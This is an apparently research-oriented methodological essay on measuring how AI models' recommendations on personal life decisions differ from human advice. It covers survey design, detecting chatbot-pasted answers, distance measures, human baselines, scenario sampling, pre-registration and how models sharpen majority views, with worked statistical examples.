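The gap also appeared in real decisions. A student who was secretly working with the researchers asked 83 others either to volunteer for unpaid experiments or to advise her on whether to volunteer. All the advisers told her to do it, while only 36% of the people she asked to volunteer agreed. In another study, students recalled a real dilemma of their own or a friend's. They had recommended the idealistic option in 51% of the cases where they gave advice and chosen it in 35% of those where they decided for themselves, even though all the advice had gone to close friends or relatives. The gap was in the same direction each time, but its size is uncertain because the student samples were small and several of the differences only just reach statistical significance.

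If advice always differed from choice by the same amount, a researcher could ask about choices and correct for the difference, but research on risk suggests that the amount varies. Polman (2012), in *Self–other decision making and loss aversion*, found in eight studies that people show less loss aversion when they choose for someone else, meaning that they give losses less weight relative to gains. Andersson and colleagues found that people took more risk for others than for themselves when losses were possible, but the same risk when losses were not possible. Participants in these studies were choosing for other people, who could not simply ignore the result as they could ignore advice. With that limitation, the results might suggest that people would recommend a move to another city more readily than they would make it, since moving puts a settled life at risk.

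*Advice versus choice* (2015), a review, finds that advice is biased towards caution when advisers have no money at stake. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, pooled 78 results from 49 studies and found no overall difference between the risks people take for themselves and for others. People took more risks for others in interpersonal decisions but fewer in medical ones. *Other people's money*, by Vlaev et al., reports that the evidence on patience is also mixed.

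A fixed correction cannot remove a gap that changes direction with the subject. If the model has to say what the asker should do, the respondents have to as well.

### Giving people and the model the same task

The AI and the human advisers need to get the same question in the same wording, with the same information about the asker, the same answer format and the same chance to ask questions.

Respondents should read the same scenario as the model and nothing more, because even a name or a photograph can affect their advice. Fadayomi (2024) reports, in a poster on three preregistered studies with 3,721 participants in total, that people were less likely to recommend the higher-status job to Black askers when the trade-off involved workplace diversity. If respondents saw the asker's photograph and the model received only text, the researcher could mistake the effect of the photograph for a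 difference between people and models.

The human advisers must read the same wording as the AI, including any hint of what the asker wants, such as "I'm leaning towards taking it", because such hints can affect the advice. Danziger and colleagues asked 107 students to recommend one of two partners for a piece of coursework: Ben, who was punctual, or Adam, who made people feel comfortable speaking up. About 70% recommended Adam when the asker already preferred him, and 50% did when the asker preferred Ben.

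The instructions given to a model are also part of the wording. Kumar and colleagues told their models to act as an empathetic mentor and write like a typical Reddit commenter, while the real commenters had no such instructions. This made the replies look more alike, but a researcher comparing recommendations would have to give respondents equivalent instructions or give the model none. The survey should also avoid asking respondents what they would choose before asking for their advice, given how much that thought alone changed the advice about medical school.

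Differences in answer format can look like differences in opinion. If people must click "take it" or "stay" while the model writes freely, only the model's answer can be "it depends". People and the model should get the same choices, including any extra answers such as "I need more information".

A friend advising someone on whether to move to a new city would probably ask if their partner could find work there. A chatbot may ask too, but a survey respondent usually can't. The simplest way to put people and models on the same footing is to allow no questions and score a single reply from each. Alternatively, the researcher can write a sheet of further facts in advance and use it to answer questions from both. This is closer to ordinary advice, but it requires live human advisers, which at least one experiment has used. Advisers who ask different questions will also learn different things,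 so the researcher should record what each one was told.

### Respondents who paste in a chatbot's answer

Some respondents will ask a chatbot and submit its answer as their own, which pulls the human results towards the model's. If a share c of respondents do this, and their chatbots give much the same advice as the model under test, then

measured gap = (1 − c) × true gap

Suppose the model recommends taking the job 80% of the time, and people answering without a chatbot recommend it 60% of the time. If a quarter of respondents paste in a chatbot's answer, the measured gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, and the model's advice appears closer to human advice than it is.

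Answers pasted from an AI are hard to spot by reading them. When Howe and colleagues asked people which of two replies a computer had written, 54% were right in one survey and 49% in the other, about the same as guessing. Kumar and colleagues' raters flagged around one in five of the Reddit comments as AI-generated.

Kumar and colleagues also took precautions with the raters, who had to write a suggested improvement for each reply. They disabled copying and pasting, told raters not to use outside tools, and excluded anyone who spent less than 15 seconds on more than half of the rating screens. They later ran ten random batches of 40 comments through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing. It classified nine batches as human-written overall and gave the tenth an AI score of 80.5%. Some raters may therefore have used a chatbot anyway, although detectors can mistake human writing for AI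 writing and miss text that AI wrote.

Respondents who can't paste a chatbot's answer into the survey can still retype it from a phone. Survey software can help detect this by recording typing rhythm, because people composing a reply usually pause and delete more than people copying one. The researcher already has hundreds of model replies to each scenario and can search respondents' answers for the same unusual phrases or the same points in the same order. Asking respondents at the end whether they used a chatbot also helps, with a promise that the answer won't affect payment. Most of these checks need text, so even respondents who only tick an option should write a sentence explaining their choice.

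None of these signs is proof, and excluding everyone who looks suspicious would remove people who naturally write long, orderly answers. It is safer to set the exclusion rule before collecting data and report results with and without the flagged respondents.

People who reply on forums can also use chatbots to write their advice, and nobody supervises them. The posts that Kumar and colleagues collected run from April 2022 to April 2024, mostly after ChatGPT's release. Using recent threads reduces the risk that the model saw the replies in training, but increases the risk that a chatbot wrote some of them.

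### When readers prefer the model's reply

Several comparisons with columnists and forum users measured which advice people liked better, so their results are not evidence that models recommend different things. In June 2023, Howe and colleagues asked GPT-4 five questions from each of ten advice columns. Each of 404 people read one question with both answers, without knowing who had written which. They tended to find GPT-4's answer more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall. Its answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' 142, so the researchers repeated the survey with 401 people and answers of about equal length. People still rated GPT-4 higher on every measure. Even so, 77% of people in the first survey and 85% in the second would rather have a human answer a question of their own.

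*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports a modest advantage for GPT-4 in a pilot from autumn 2023. The pilot used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, and the researchers showed GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing so that the styles would be similar. Readers who didn't know the source chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's as more useful 57% of the time. The figure was 59.6% among online participants, 55.5% among ethics scholars and clergy, and 51.3% among MBA students, and only the figure for online participants was clearly above half. Matching the style may have reduced GPT-4's advantage, but the columnists and readers also differed from those in the earlier surveys.

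Kumar and colleagues recruited 161 people who worked in jobs such as teaching, coaching, counselling and human resources. For two of the 50 posts, each person judged the two Reddit comments, one reply from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5, all unlabelled. The models' replies, generated in August 2025, scored higher than even the top-voted comments for effectiveness, clarity, support and fit to the asker, and the raters ranked them higher overall. In a check on 20 newer posts, three of the researchers rated the likely effectiveness of GPT-4o's replies at 5.98 out of 7, against 4.73 for the top comments. They also judged GPT-4o's replies more focused on pleasing the asker (5.03 against 3.45).

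Their second study gives the best reason to think that readers can prefer one reply to another even when both make the same recommendation. GPT-5 edited the top-voted comments on 25 posts, with instructions to keep the original message and change as little as possible. It also edited GPT-4o's replies, and a second edited version of each followed the earlier raters' suggestions. When 49 new raters compared the four versions, they most often ranked the human comments edited without those suggestions as best overall. Editing had lengthened these comments from an average of 113 words to 317.

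One poster was 31, unemployed, lonely and in good physical shape, and the top comment was a single sentence advising him to become a fitness instructor. GPT-5's edited version kept that advice and added an email to send to a gym, a cheap certificate and a minimum routine for bad days. GPT-4o's own reply also suggested personal training, among several other ideas. The editing added new advice as well as better wording, and the raters did not see the unedited comments beside the edited ones, so the study can't show how much either contributed to the ratings. When the raters considered long-term benefit instead, they put the edited GPT-4o replies first.

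Readers may still care whether a reply contains a clear recommendation. For four dilemmas in Meincke and colleagues' main experiment, with 642 people, the share of readers who chose GPT-4's advice was lower than the share of a separate group who had said, before seeing any advice, that they would choose AI. In those four, Appiah gave clear instructions and GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

None of the three studies measured how often the human and the model recommended the same option. All three teams have shared their data, so another researcher could code the recommendations in each pair of replies and check whether readers still prefer the model's reply when both recommend the same option.

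## Measuring how far the two sets of recommendations lie apart

Suppose 200 people and one model give advice on the job-offer case, using a scale from 1 (definitely decline) to 5 (definitely take it), where 3 means the options are equally good. The model answers 50 times, each time in a new conversation. The figures in this example are invented.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
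| 200 people | 10% | 25% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| 50 model replies | 0% | 4% | 36% | 56% | 4% |

The model leans further towards taking the job than people do, and it almost never advises declining, whereas 35% of people would. But people say "definitely take it" nearly four times as often as the model does. Researchers use several measures because no single number describes all of these differences.

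### The signed gap

The simplest measure compares average answers. Each average is the sum of the answers multiplied by their shares:

people: 1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.15 = 3.15

model: 2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.56 + 5 × 0.04 = 3.60

The signed gap is the model's average minus the people's, here +0.45 of a step towards taking the job. It is the natural measure for detecting a direction because it has a sign, but it can miss large differences. An adviser who answered 3 in 85% of replies and 4 in the rest would also average 3.15, so the signed gap would be zero even though this adviser never tells anyone to decline.

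Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in real data in *Beyond Averages*. They had ten models answer a 2010 Korean survey about buying instant noodles under 12 promotions. Several models came reasonably close to the average number of packs people said they would buy. But by the Wasserstein distance (explained below), which compares all the answers, every model was further from people than a crude baseline that ignored the promotions and always reproduced the overall human answers. The baseline's distance was 0.64, and the best model's was 1.47.

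### Total variation distance

Total variation distance compares the share of each answer. It is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

½ × (0.10 + 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.26 + 0.11) = 0.42

A distance of 0.42 means that 42% of the model's replies would have to change for its shares to match the people's. The measure runs from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no answers in common). With two options, it is the difference between the two groups' shares for either option, so a model that recommends the job 75% of the time is 0.15 away from people who recommend it 60% of the time.

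Total variation ignores the order of the answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question that everyone answers "A great deal". A model that always answers "A fair amount" and one that always answers "Not at all" would both be at the maximum distance from the human answers. The measure therefore suits options without an order, such as "take it", "decline" and "depends".

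### Wasserstein distance

On an ordered scale, Wasserstein distance also measures how far answers would have to move for one set to match the other. *ChronoCulture* (2026) sets out how to calculate it for survey answers using cumulative shares (the share of answers at or below each point).

| Answers at or below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Model | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
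| People minus model | +0.10 | +0.31 | +0.15 | −0.11 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.67, so the people's answers would have to move by two-thirds of a step on average to match the model's. Dividing that sum by 4, the greatest possible distance on this scale, gives 0.17, which can be compared with results from scales of other lengths.

Adding the same differences with their signs kept gives the signed gap, 0.45. Making the human recommendations match the model's takes 0.56 of a step of movement towards the job and 0.11 away from it. Some movement away is needed because people choose 5 more often than the model does. The Wasserstein distance would equal the size of the signed gap if all the movement went in one direction.

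Santurkar and colleagues used this distance to compare nine models with the American public on 1,498 opinion-poll questions. They subtracted the scaled distance from 1 to get an alignment score. The model in the job-offer case would score 0.83. An adviser who picked from the five answers at random would score higher, at 0.94, because people's answers to this scenario are widely spread.

The choice of measure can change a published conclusion. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had small open models answer 59 questions about the economy as members of the public, before and after the training that turns them into chat models. Before that training, the models' answers were closer to people's answers than an even split across the options was in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 of 21 by total variation. The models often missed the exact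 option but landed near it. After chat training, their answers were further from people's on both measures, and their total variation averaged 0.37 to 0.46, compared with 0.27 for an even split.

Some papers use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also ignores the order of the answers. In the job-offer case it is 0.18 (with base-2 logarithms). Its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0.43, so readers need to check which of the two a paper reports. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models looked well aligned with human experts on the divergence but poorly aligned on a chi-square measure, which penalised them more for choosing answers that people rarely gave.

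### Standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far answers typically fall from their own average. It is about 1.24 for the people and 0.63 for the model, so the model's recommendations vary about half as much. It applies only to answers on an ordered scale and doesn't measure where on that scale they lie. For free text, a researcher could calculate the effective number of advice styles instead.

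Four advisers' results on the job-offer case show how the measures differ.

| Adviser | Mean | Signed gap | Total variation | Wasserstein | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.15 | – | – | – | 1.24 |
| Model | 3.60 | +0.45 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Picks at random | 3.00 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.41 |
| Answers 3 (85%) or 4 (15%) | 3.15 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

The adviser with no signed gap is the furthest from people by both distance measures, and the one who picks at random is the closest. A random adviser would be much further from people on scenarios where nearly everyone recommends the same thing, which is one reason to use many scenarios.

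### The human baseline

Two groups of people would not give identical answers either, and the divergence between them is the human baseline. The simplest way to get this baseline is to divide the 200 people at random into two groups of 100, so any difference between the groups is due to chance.

For an answer with share p, the difference between the halves typically varies by √(2p(1 − p)/100). For the five answers this gives 0.042, 0.061, 0.057, 0.065 and 0.051, which add up to 0.276. The average difference, ignoring signs, is about 0.8 times as large, and total variation takes half the sum:

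½ × 0.8 × 0.276 ≈ 0.11

The two halves therefore differ by about 0.11 on average by chance alone, and would rarely differ by more than 0.2. The average Wasserstein distance between them is about 0.18. The model's distances of 0.42 and 0.67 are well above both averages.

The baseline depends on the size of the groups. Two groups of 20 people would typically be about 0.25 apart, so a study that small could report a large distance between a model and people even if the two agree completely. The model in the example gave only 50 replies, so a fairer baseline is the distance between 50 people and another 200, which is about 0.12. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) also matches group sizes. It uses a corrected distance that averages zero when two groups don't really differ, so it can be slightly negative.

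Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tested how well GPT-4.1 predicted answers to 22 new questions in a survey of Baltimore residents. They ranked the questions by average answer, and the model's ranking correlated with the residents' at 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they randomly split the residents in half 1,000 times, the two halves' rankings typically correlated at 0.98, so sampling noise explains almost none of the model's shortfall. When they instead ranked the questions by how far conservatives and liberals disagreed, the model's correlation was only 0.08, but the two halves of residents reached just 0.35, so there was much less of a pattern to predict.

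Comparing random halves shows only how much difference to expect from chance. To judge whether a difference is large in ordinary terms, a researcher can compare it with the differences between groups of people who might disagree, such as older and younger respondents. Santurkar and colleagues found that each of 60 demographic groups was closer in opinion to the public as a whole than any of the nine models was. On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. The models dated from 2022 or earlier and were giving opinions instead of advice, so the result may not hold for current chatbots advising on a job offer.

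### From one scenario to many

A researcher can test whether a model favours change by calculating the signed gap for many scenarios and checking whether it depends on the labels given to the options beforehand. In this invented set of eight, 5 always means "definitely yes".

| Question | Does "yes" mean change? | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Should I take the job in another city? | Yes (1) | +0.45 |
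| Should I move abroad? | Yes (1) | +0.30 |
| Should I leave my partner? | Yes (1) | −0.10 |
| Should I have a child? | Yes (1) | +0.35 |
| Should I stay in my profession? | No (0) | −0.20 |
| Should I keep the family house? | No (0) | +0.05 |
| Should I stay at university? | No (0) | −0.30 |
| Should I go on living near my parents? | No (0) | +0.05 |

A regression finds the line that best fits these gaps:

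gap = a + b × change

With only one yes/no label, we can calculate a and b from two averages. The average gap is −0.10 when "yes" means the status quo and +0.25 when it means change, so a = −0.10 and b = 0.25 − (−0.10) = 0.35. The model favors "yes" more than people do when it means change, and less than they do when it means the status quo.

The lean towards change is about 0.18 of a step per scenario, half of 0.35, because the 0.35 includes it twice, once as a push towards "yes" and once as a push towards "no". If the model's general tilt towards "yes" is the same in both groups, it equals the average of all eight gaps, 0.075.

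This calculation needs enough scenarios of both kinds, unlike the questions that Cahyono and Subramanian printed, where "yes" almost always meant change.

The standard error of b, which measures how much b would typically vary from one set of scenarios to another, is 0.15. With so few scenarios, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.72. This just includes zero, so the result is only weak evidence of a direction. Four times as many scenarios with similar scatter would halve the standard error.

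A second label can be added in the same way:

gap = a + b × change + c × serves the asker

Here b is the effect of change among options that serve the asker equally well, and c is the effect of serving the asker among options that involve the same amount of change. The regression can separate these effects only if some scenarios, such as the companion to the job-offer case, have change without serving the asker or the reverse.

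Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, used a more elaborate regression to study how models choose between standard and premium products. It compared choices about the same pair of products in different shopping contexts and corrected for which product came first. All 12 models chose the premium product more often when the context suggested pleasure than when it suggested practicality, but the contexts' effects on how the models weighed price and quality varied widely. One such context made Gemma 27B less sensitive to both price and quality and Qwen 8B more sensitive to both, a difference that an average over models would have hidden. Sun and colleagues took their human benchmark from economic theory and earlier experiments, so they could not calculate signed gaps between the models' answers and people's answers to the same questions.

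A model may match people on every scenario taken separately but differ in how its answers correlate across scenarios. For example, people who recommend taking the job may also tend to recommend moving abroad, and distances measured one scenario at a time can't show whether the model's answers follow the same pattern. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* compared two ways of making models answer like particular groups. One came closer to people on individual questions, and the other did slightly better at reproducing the correlations between answers, but neither reproduced those correlations well.

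### Why more replies cannot replace more scenarios

If the conclusion is meant to cover personal decisions in general, the scenarios are a sample of those decisions, just as the participants are a sample of people. Asking a model about one job offer 5,000 times gives a precise estimate of what it recommends for that offer, but doesn't show what it would recommend to someone deciding whether to have a child.

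Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates these two sources of uncertainty for a model. With a term added for the people, it becomes:

(standard error)² = (variance of the true gaps + model variance/K + human variance/M) / n

Here n is the number of scenarios, K is the number of model replies to each scenario, and M is the number of people answering each scenario. Increasing K reduces only the second term, increasing M reduces only the third, and increasing n reduces every term.

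Suppose the true gaps have a variance of 0.16 across scenarios, and the model's and people's answers vary as much as in the job-offer case (0.40 and 1.53). If different people answer each scenario, the standard error of the average gap is as follows.

| Scenarios | Model replies to each | People answering each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 200 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 500 | 200 | 0.130 |
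| 10 | 500 | 2,000 | 0.127 |
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 0.056 |

The first and last designs use the same number of answers, 500 from the model and 2,000 from people, but the last spreads them over 100 scenarios, which cuts the standard error by more than half. However, its five model replies and 20 human answers per scenario are too few to measure total variation on any single scenario, because chance alone would produce a value of about 0.4. A researcher who wants both a small standard error and reliable measurements for single scenarios could collect a few answers on most scenarios and many on a smaller set.

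The first few repeats of each question are still worthwhile. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on many tests and found that variation between repeated answers was typically larger than variation due to the choice of questions, so averaging several answers made the comparisons considerably more sensitive. But further repeats soon stop helping. In *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of models with people on psychology experiments, going from 5 to 50 runs of Gemma 4 26B per item made no material difference to how well its answers fitted people's.

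Repeating the same wording also can't show whether a model would answer differently if the scenario were worded another way. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates variation due to the item, the wording and repeated runs. A researcher can do the same by using two or three wordings of each scenario.

Treating the chosen scenarios as if they were the only possible ones is an old mistake in psychology. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) traces the argument against it to a 1973 paper by Clark on experiments with words, and applies that argument to claims about GPT-4. Suppose that in the first design above, the true average gap over all possible scenarios is zero. An analysis that counts only the variation within the ten scenarios would use a standard error of about 0.04 instead of 0.133, and would wrongly report a significant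 gap in one direction or the other 56% of the time. With ten times as many replies and people, it would do so about 85% of the time. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) notes that this false-positive rate can rise towards 100% as a study adds participants.

To avoid this, the researcher can calculate one gap per scenario and analyse those gaps, as in the regression above. A mixed-effects model, which treats both scenarios and people as samples, also avoids the problem while using the individual answers.

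The analysis should group related scenarios, because 20 versions of the job offer are not 20 independent decisions. Miller found that grouping related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual confidence intervals when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions, and most sets of life decisions will be that small.

### Deciding the analysis in advance

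A researcher who has seen the results could drop an inconvenient scenario, relabel an option or switch from total variation to Wasserstein distance until AI advice appeared to differ from human advice in a particular direction. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* lists the choice of test items among the decisions that give researchers this freedom. Pre-registration limits this freedom by recording a dated plan before the data exist.

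Bafna and colleagues registered their plan on July 8, 2026, before the Baltimore survey began. The plan fixed the model's predictions, the hypotheses, the tests and the thresholds for success. Because the survey had not yet been run, GPT-4.1 could not have learned the answers in training. Four of the six main predictions succeeded, and the paper also reports the two that failed. A study of advice should register the scenarios and their labels, the treatment of "it depends", the main measure and the one or two labels it mainly intends to test.

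Testing many labels also raises the chance of a false positive. Five models and four labels make 20 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would appear significant even if no model leaned in any direction, and the chance of at least one false positive would be 64% if the tests were independent. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here. Bafna and colleagues used 1% instead of 5% for their comparisons between groups of residents. Any other pattern the researcher notices is worth reporting as a lead to test on new scenarios.

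### Opposite gaps that cancel

If a model recommends leaving jobs more often than people do, but leaving relationships less often, the two differences may nearly cancel out in the average. Researchers can detect this by also reporting the average size of the differences, ignoring their signs. Noise inflates this second average, so it needs to be compared with the same measure between groups of human advisers.

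A study of risk has gaps that partly cancel. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, had two models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, predict how people in four cities would choose between lotteries. Higher scores mean more aversion to risk. The results for o1-mini were:

| City | People surveyed | People's score | o1-mini's score | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
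| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 0.641 | +0.221 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 0.509 | −0.256 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.802 | +0.492 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.229 | +0.099 |

Song and colleagues conclude that both models were generally more risk-averse than people. That holds for GPT-4o in all four cities, but o1-mini was less risk-averse than people in Hong Kong. Because three-quarters of the respondents lived there, o1-mini's average gap is +0.14 (more risk-averse than people) if every city counts equally and −0.14 (less risk-averse) if every respondent does. Ignoring signs, the average gap is 0.27. Both models are now out of date, but the choice of weighting can reverse the sign of the average in any study that pools groups of unequal size.

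### Typical errors and their traces in the data

Some errors leave a recognisable pattern, so it is worth plotting the answers to each scenario before calculating anything.

| Error | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Some answer scales run backwards | In those scenarios, people and the model lean strongly to opposite sides of the midpoint |
| The researcher set the temperature to zero | Nearly all of the model's replies to a scenario are identical, even where people are split |
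| The midpoint also serves as "it depends" | The model's answers pile up at 3, and the pile shrinks when "I need more information" is available |
| Too few people answered | The distance falls steadily as more people are added |
| Respondents pasted in a chatbot's answers | The gap is smaller among respondents whom the checks flagged |
| One scenario produces the whole result | The regression result changes sharply when that scenario is left out |
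| The analysis treats all replies as independent | The standard error keeps shrinking as replies are added to the same scenarios |

Readers can misinterpret correct data if they mistake the direction of the scale. On one of the Baltimore questions, about how often people walk, GPT-4.1 predicted an average of 0.30, while residents' answers averaged 0.67. Higher numbers meant walking less, so the model overestimated how often people walk.

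Published results also include cases where most answers cluster on one option. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a question about religion answered on a scale from 1 to 10. Among middle-aged American men, 37% answered 10 and the rest were widely spread, while 90% of the model's answers were 5. The model may have been avoiding a position, in which case the large distance between the two sets of answers reflects evasion more than disagreement.

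Taking a majority vote before comparing answers also hides some of the variation in them. Song and colleagues asked each lottery question three times and kept the answer that came up at least twice. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time, a vote of three returns it 78% of the time, so the model's answers seem more consistent than they are. This would look like sharpening, in which a model chooses the human majority's option more often than people do.

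Asking a model to predict human advice when the aim is to measure its own is an error that shows only in the prompts, not in the data. A model can often predict the spread of people's answers better than its own answers reproduce it. In the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, chat models matched the public's answers much more closely when they estimated the percentages directly than when they answered as individuals. A researcher who asks "What would most people advise?" may therefore find little distance between the model's advice and people's, even though someone who asks the same model "Should I take the job?" gets quite different advice.

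## Which results would show a model to be a distinct source of guidance

If 60% of people and 75% of a model's replies advise the asker to take a job, whether the model is a distinct source of guidance depends on what "distinct" means. Its advice may differ in content, so askers get recommendations they would seldom hear from people. It may add information about what turns out well, so someone who consults the model as well as friends ends up happier with the result. Or it may have a separate effect on decisions, so people act differently after consulting the model than after consulting a friend. Any of these can be true without the others. A model whose advice was always to move would differ in content but add no information, and advice identical to a friend's could still change more decisions if people trusted the model more.

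Most published comparisons are about the content of advice. At least five explanations could account for a difference in content even if the model has no lasting tendency of its own, and a researcher should choose a test for each before seeing any results.

| Explanation of the gap | Test |
|---|---|
| Chance | Compare it with the gap between two groups of people, over many scenarios |
| A wording habit, such as saying "no" or picking the second option | Reverse the question and the order of the options |
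| Sharpening | Check scenarios in which most people advise against change |
| Resemblance to one human group, such as educated Westerners or counsellors | Put the same scenarios to that group |
| A quirk of one model release | Repeat the study with other releases and other companies' models |

If a model's advice leans the same way as a human group's, the resemblance explains where the lean comes from but doesn't remove it. A model that advised like a counsellor would still give many people advice that their friends wouldn't, but the advice would express counsellors' opinions.

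Comparing answers across languages is another way to check for wording habits. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, eight models chose to confront the other person 34.1% of the time in the English baseline and 28.8% when they generated their answers in speakers' native languages, although the final question was the same. A five-point gap between a model and people could therefore come from the language alone.

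### Sharpening

One equation separates sharpening, or exaggerating the majority's choice, from a direction:

logit q = a + k × logit p

Here p is the share of people who recommend the change option in a scenario, and q is the share of the model's replies that do. The logit of a share is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. k measures how strongly the model exaggerates the majority, and a measures how far it leans toward or away from the change option. With a = 0 and k = 1, the model reproduces people's shares exactly.

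Suppose a = 0 and k = 4. When 60% of people recommend the job, the odds in its favour are 1.5 to 1. The model raises those odds to the fourth power, giving about 5.1 to 1, so it recommends the job in about 84% of its replies. If only 40% of people recommend change in another scenario, the model recommends it in about 16% of its replies. In both cases, the model only exaggerates the majority view. A nonzero value of a would show that it favours one direction independently of the majority.

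| People recommending change | Sharpening only (a = 0, k = 4) | Direction only (a = 1, k = 1) | Both (a = 1, k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 40% | 1% |
| 40% | 16% | 64% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 60% | 84% | 80% | 93% |
| 80% | 99.6% | 92% | 99.9% |

On the job offer alone, with 60% of people in favour, sharpening and a direction are almost impossible to tell apart (84% and 80%). They are easy to tell apart once most people advise against change. Strong sharpening can also hide a direction. The model in the last column leans towards change, but it goes against the human majority only in scenarios where between 44% and 50% of people recommend change. The switching point (here 44%), where logit p = −a/k, is worth reporting because the value of a alone would suggest a larger practical difference.

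An unbalanced set of scenarios can make sharpening look like a preference for or against change. Suppose 60% of people favour change in eight scenarios out of ten, and 40% do in the other two. On average, people recommend change 56% of the time, while the pure sharpener recommends it 70% of the time. This 14-point gap appears even though the sharpener has no preference for change. A regression of signed gaps on change labels would have the same problem, so the researcher needs to include the share of people who favour change in each scenario in the analysis.

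Published comparisons often find that models sharpen human preferences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2024 study by Takemoto of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models mostly shared people's overall preferences but applied them almost deterministically, while people's answers were more graded. *Failure to Mix* (2025) tested whether models could vary their answers on request. When the prompt asked for one of two words with a probability of 49%, all the replies gave the same word. At exactly 50%, the models favoured particular words out of habit, such as "sun" for Gemini 2.5 Pro and "moon" for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model's preference that appears only when people are evenly split may therefore reflect a similarly trivial habit.

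One possible cause of the sharpening is the temperature setting. If a model had learned the share of people who give each answer perfectly and answered in one word, a temperature of 0.25 would produce exactly k = 4. Sharpening at the usual temperature of 1 must have another cause. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) suggests that the task itself is partly responsible. Language models' predictions of individual survey answers had 67% to 85% of the variance of the real answers, and predictions from a random forest, an ordinary statistical method, had 72%. Any method that guesses a person's answer from little information will drift towards the average. Safety training had no consistent effect, since removing some of it increased the variance for one model and reduced it for another.

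### Noise in the human shares

The equation uses p, the true share of people who would recommend change, but a researcher can only estimate p from a sample. Sampling error in that estimate makes k look smaller than it is, and can also make a direction appear where there is none.

Suppose the pure sharpener (a = 0, k = 4) is tested on scenarios in which, on average, about 60% of people favour change, with most scenarios between 35% and 80%. If 20 people answer each scenario, the fitted k would be about 2.2 and the fitted a about 0.7. The researcher would conclude that the model recommends change in two-thirds of its replies when people are evenly split, although the true figure is half. With 200 people per scenario, the fitted k would be about 3.7 and the fitted a about 0.1.

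A simple check is to refit the line with the shares from a second group of people in place of the model's. The true line then has k = 1, but with 20 people in the first group the fitted k would be only about 0.55. Dividing the model's fitted k of 2.2 by 0.55 recovers the true value of 4, and a line with that slope through the average scenario again gives a = 0. The logit of 0% or 100% is infinite, so for unanimous scenarios researchers commonly add half a recommendation to each side.

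This noise makes one of the best-known results harder to interpret. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compared ten models with forum users on 1,618 moral dilemmas, asking each model for as many judgments as people had given. The share of "acceptable" judgments from GPT models differed from people's by 25 percentage points on average. The difference was small when people agreed with each other and rose to about 34 points on the dilemmas that split them most evenly. On many of those dilemmas, even the best models gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

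This result is at best suggestive evidence of a direction, and it concerns moral judgments, not recommendations. A pure sharpener should label about half of the evenly split dilemmas "acceptable", so a departure from half could indicate a direction. But the collection has only 32 human judgments per dilemma on average, and the forum's users say "acceptable" more often than not. In dilemmas where those judgments happened to split evenly, the true share of users who would say "acceptable" was probably somewhat above half, and a sharpener would then label most of those dilemmas "acceptable".

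### The life-story study

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) report what looks like strong evidence that a model understands people's preferences. They wrote 28 life stories of three to five paragraphs, including one about a folk musician who tours with her brothers, never marries and dies of meningitis. They varied details such as income and age at death. About 2,900 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population, read pairs of these stories and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The researchers told a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American and gave it the same pairs. They had not yet published the human results, so the model could not have learned them in training.

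Two people who read the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22). GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered directly (0.33) and 68% when it reasoned first (0.36). The model's choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

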